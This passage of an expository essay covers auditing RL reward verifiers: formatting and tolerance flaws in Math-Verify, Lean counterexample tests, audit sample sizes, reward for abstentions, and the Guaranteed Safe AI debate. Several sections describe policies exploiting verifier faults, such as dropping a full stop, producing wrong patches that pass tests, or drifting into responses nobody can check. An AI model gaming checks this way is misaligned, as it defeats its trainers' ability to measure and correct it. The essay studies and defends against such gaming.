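Math-Verify's two settings disagreed on 49.9 percent of equivalent pairs. Xin found that spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0 percent of the failures under the default setting. Earlier researchers had attributed such failures to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, the notation for typesetting mathematics. A full stop after a correct answer could be enough for Math-Verify to reject it. Developers can easily fix most of these formatting problems once they know about them.

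The three-step check accepted every equivalent answer on which it reached a verdict, but rewrites that changed the meaning exposed a serious fault. When Xin added or subtracted 1, the check rejected all the altered answers if the key was below 10,000 and accepted all of them if it was 10,000 or more. It allows a relative error of 0.01 percent, and 1 is exactly 0.01 percent of 10,000. The false positive rate over all 1,287 altered answers was 16.0 percent, which doesn't show that the errors depended on the size of the key.

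Xin did not train any models, so the audit doesn't measure the effect on a policy. A policy could learn to leave out a full stop, just as a policy learned to avoid a formatting mark in experiments by Egashira and colleagues. The fault above 10,000 is harder to exploit because the policy still has to come within 1 of the right answer.

Rewriting an answer mostly tests the encoding and the acceptance rule. The throwing checker would pass if a tester changed 60 metres to 6,000 centimetres or threw the ball north instead of east. To find the error in its physics, the tester needs a relation that holds in the world but not in the checker's model. For example, in air, a heavier ball of the same size should fly farther at the same speed and angle. The checker computes the same distance for both balls, so it fails the test, but only someone who already had air resistance in mind would have tried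 it.

### Trying to prove the opposite

Formal statements permit a test that physics does not. Suppose a statement says that every $x$ satisfying the hypotheses $H$ also satisfies the conclusion $C$. Before training a policy on it, a developer can ask a prover for either of two proofs:

$$\exists x\,\bigl(H(x) \land \lnot C(x)\bigr) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \forall x\;\lnot H(x)$$

If the first test succeeds, it produces a counterexample, so the statement is false. This test catches the misstated problem about the sets $M$ and $N$. If the second test succeeds, it shows that the hypotheses contradict each other, as they do in the theorem about periodic words. Lean can check the proof behind either result, so neither test raises false alarms about the formal statement itself.

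If neither search succeeds, the statement may be faithful, the prover may have been too weak, or the statement may be true and consistent but easier than the original question. The Lean version of Erdős problem 480 and the competition problem reduced to $2^6 + 6^2 = 100$ would both pass these tests. Ammanamanchi and colleagues distinguish errors that leave out required content from errors that misrepresent it. The first kind usually produces a weaker statement, which the tests miss and a policy can exploit. To find such mismatches of meaning, they use language models with prompts designed to miss few faults, even if they raise more false alarms, and leave the final judgement to people.

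### Second models and deliberate attacks

Comparing a verifier with a second model is informative if the two rest on different assumptions. A simulator with drag would match the throwing checker on slow throws and differ on many long ones, so the differences would show where the checker stops being accurate. The second model can have errors of its own, as long as it differs from the verifier where the verifier is wrong. An auditor can then decide which model is wrong in each case. Using a solver to compare legal formalizations works the same way and, like any comparison, misses errors that both versions share.

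A developer can also search for responses that the verifier accepts and a better method rejects. An average error rate is a poor guide to what such a search would find. Dann and colleagues point out that a simulator could predict 99 percent of steps correctly and still fail on one crucial step that a policy learns to repeat. They recommend reporting the largest gap between simulated and real value over a set of policies kept aside for testing. Getting the best achievable reward right is not enough, because two worlds can have the same best reward and require completely different behaviour to reach it.

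What a search finds depends on the effort put into it. Gupta and Joshi report an attack on the tests for programming tasks in which a single attempt found a wrong patch that passed the tests for 18.4 percent of tasks, and repeated attempts found one for 28.5 percent. A search can prove that a fault exists but not that there is none, because a different searcher or a larger budget might find one, and a long training run may search harder. The search also needs a correct way to judge what the verifier accepts. If the attacker and the developer both ignore the effect of air on a throw, they will agree that every accepted throw is fine.

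Measurement depends less on anyone's model of the domain than any other test. The result of a real throw reflects drag, wind, slopes and roofs, whether or not anyone thought of them. But it covers only the conditions of that throw, and using the instruments requires further assumptions. In the A-Lab dispute, for example, critics argued that the analysis had matched disordered crystals to ordered structures. Since measurements are expensive, their number and placement matter a great deal.

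### How many audits are enough

Suppose an auditor obtains the true verdict for 300 randomly chosen responses and finds that the verifier was right every time. If the verifier's error rate were $p$, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. That probability is 5 percent when $p$ is 0.99 percent, so the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. For a random sample of $n$ responses with no errors, the limit is roughly $3/n$.

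Even with a limit of 1 percent, there can be a small region in which every verdict is wrong. If that region holds 0.5 percent of responses, the chance that all 300 audits miss it is $0.995^{300}$, or 22 percent.

| Share of responses in the faulty region | Chance that 300 random audits miss it | Audits for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | less than one in a million | 59 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 299 |
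| 0.5% | 22.2% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 74.1% | 2,995 |

Training can make a missed region much larger. If the verifier accepts only responses from the faulty region on some question, then under the idealized training equation, a region that starts with 0.5 percent of responses contains half of them at $t = 5.3$ and 99 percent at $t = 9.9$. If the verifier also accepts correct responses, the equation keeps the ratio of faulty-region responses to correct ones constant, so the region would stay small. But the equation treats each response separately. In a real policy, learning one kind of response can make another more likely, as Moya and colleagues showed, so a small region may grow even when the verifier also accepts correct responses.

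Aiming audits at responses the developer already suspects can make them much more likely to find a fault. Suppose a developer suspects 2 percent of the responses, for instance all throws above 24 metres per second, and the faulty region lies within them. A quarter of the suspected responses then have wrong verdicts, and 20 audits there would have a 0.3 percent chance of missing the fault. To get the overall error rate, the developer multiplies the error rate among suspected responses by their share of all responses, which gives 25 percent of 2 percent, or 0.5 percent, and adds the corresponding figure for the rest. Some audits should remain random to catch faults that nobody suspected.

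Good cases to test are those on the assumption list, those where a second model disagrees with the verifier, and responses that have recently become more common. Testers can choose some of these cases before training starts. Zhang's audit, for example, used few resources to find where programming tests were vulnerable to false positives.

Spreading audits across training can catch a fault that a larger audit at the start would miss. Suppose the faulty region holds 0.5 percent of responses at the first checkpoint, 2 percent at the second and 8 percent at the third. An auditor who checks 300 responses at the first checkpoint has a 22 percent chance of missing the region, compared with 0.15 percent for one who checks 60 at each checkpoint, or 180 altogether. The second auditor usually finds the fault later, after the policy has learned some of it, so the developer may have to return to an earlier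 version of the policy.

There is some evidence that verifiers get worse as policies improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that rejected 68 percent of wrong responses from weaker models but only 17 percent of those from stronger ones. It also rejected 49.0 percent of correct responses on difficult problems, compared with 0.6 percent on the easiest. These figures compare different models, and nobody has yet directly measured how much a one-off audit understates exploitable errors during reinforcement learning.

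*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) used a small sample to check its verifiers. A language model proposes counterexamples to mathematical statements, and a separate program for each theorem, written by another language model, checks them. The researchers first planned to test these programs with hand-written cases but decided to judge real outputs instead. An author with graduate training examined 177 outputs from several training configurations, 101 that the programs had accepted and 76 that they had rejected, and found no case where an incorrect program was responsible for the result.

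If the samples were random, this puts the rate of such faults below about 2.9 percent for accepted outputs and 3.9 percent for rejected ones, with 95 percent confidence. The audit would have missed a faulty region holding 0.5 percent of the accepted outputs 60 percent of the time. It used outputs from trained policies, which makes it more relevant than a test on fixed examples, but all 177 came from test theorems, and the collection covers 3,485 theorems with their own programs. A fault in one of the programs used for training would not have appeared in the sample, though it might have shown up indirectly if it taught the policy a habit that also worked on the test theorems.

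### A third verdict

A verifier that can detect the limits of its domain can abstain instead of accepting or rejecting an input, as one of the crystal verifiers does when it has too few reference structures. Xin separately measures coverage, the share of inputs that receive a verdict. Without this measure, a program that crashes on every wrong answer of some kind would appear to have a false positive rate of zero on those answers.

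The trainer still has to decide how an abstention should affect the policy. Suppose the verifier accepts 20 percent of the responses to a question, rejects 40 percent and abstains on 40 percent. The table shows the reward for each kind of response minus the average reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Treatment of abstentions | Accepted | Abstained | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
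| Reward 0 | +0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Reward 0.5 | +0.60 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| Reward 1 | +0.40 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Masked | +0.67 | 0 | −0.33 |

Giving "unknown" a reward of 0 treats it the same as "wrong". The policy learns to produce responses the verifier can judge, and correct responses it can't judge become less likely. A cautious developer may want this, but a developer using a crystal generator to find new materials would not, because the generator would learn to propose only materials similar to known ones.

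If an abstention gets a reward of 0.5, the policy maximizes its expected reward by leaving the verifier's domain whenever its chance of acceptance inside that domain is below one half. On hard questions, it would learn to produce responses that nobody can check. A reward of 1 makes this worse, because an abstention then gets the same reward as a correct answer.

Masking leaves abstained responses out of both the average and the update. In the idealized equation, their share stays the same, so the policy would end with 60 percent accepted and 40 percent unchecked responses. Masking is equivalent to giving each abstention the average reward of the checked responses, and it is the most neutral of the four treatments. Still, a weak response loses probability if the verifier can judge it but not if it falls outside the domain. In a real policy, the unchecked share can also change because the probabilities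 of all responses depend on the same parameters.

The treatment makes no difference if the verifier abstains on a whole question, for instance because the throwing speed is too high. All responses in the group then earn the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from the question. It will answer such questions with whatever it has learned elsewhere, quite possibly the formula that ignores air resistance. To teach it anything better, the developer has to send these questions to a method that takes more resources.

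The rule for abstaining is also a model and can be wrong. A limit of 24 metres per second protects against errors from ignoring drag, but not against errors from ignoring a low roof. If the policy's responses affect whether the verifier abstains, training can also teach the policy to exploit flaws in this limit, so audits should cover responses just inside it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

All these tests are easier if the verifier's model is explicit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases a general approach to AI safety on an explicit model. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of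 harm instead of ruling harm out.

Like every verdict of the throwing checker, a proof of safety "relative to the world model" is reliable only if the model is accurate. If the world model contains no air and the specification requires the ball to land within 5 metres of its target, there is a valid proof that the throw at 20.4 degrees is safe. The proposal doesn't remove model mismatch, but it lets reviewers read the model and argue about it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much assurance they offer. A black-box simulator learned from data ranks low, a causal model that human experts have audited ranks higher, and a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics ranks higher still.

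Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, not the world, and that the most serious threats involve systems too complex to model accurately enough. Proving that a DNA sequence cannot harm people, for example, would require a reliable model of its effects on the human body. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the current state of the world, which nobody can collect for a whole society.

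Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's co-authors, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that guarantees hold only relative to a model, but argues that they can be useful without a complete model of the world. Engineers already accept such guarantees for aircraft and power stations. A model can also be deliberately cautious. It could allow for any loss of range between 0 and 30 percent, rather than compute exactly where the ball lands, and certify only throws that would hit at every loss in that range. At 60 metres with a 5-metre tolerance, no throw would qualify because the possible landing points are too far apart, so the system would have to refuse.

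The labour needed to write proofs is much less of a concern now that AI systems write Lean proofs of more than a million lines. Validating a verifier's assumptions has not become easier to the same degree. An AI system can propose missing assumptions and write a better simulator, but someone still has to run the physical experiments that test them.

The critics are therefore right about open-ended settings, at least for now, but the proposal's defenders have a good case for bounded ones. A power grid controller has a fixed set of switches, and engineers can measure what happens when it uses them. The effects of an assistant that can send any message to anyone depend on how people react, and no validated model predicts that. Making the model more cautious doesn't solve this problem, because a verifier that allowed for every possible reaction would certify almost no messages.
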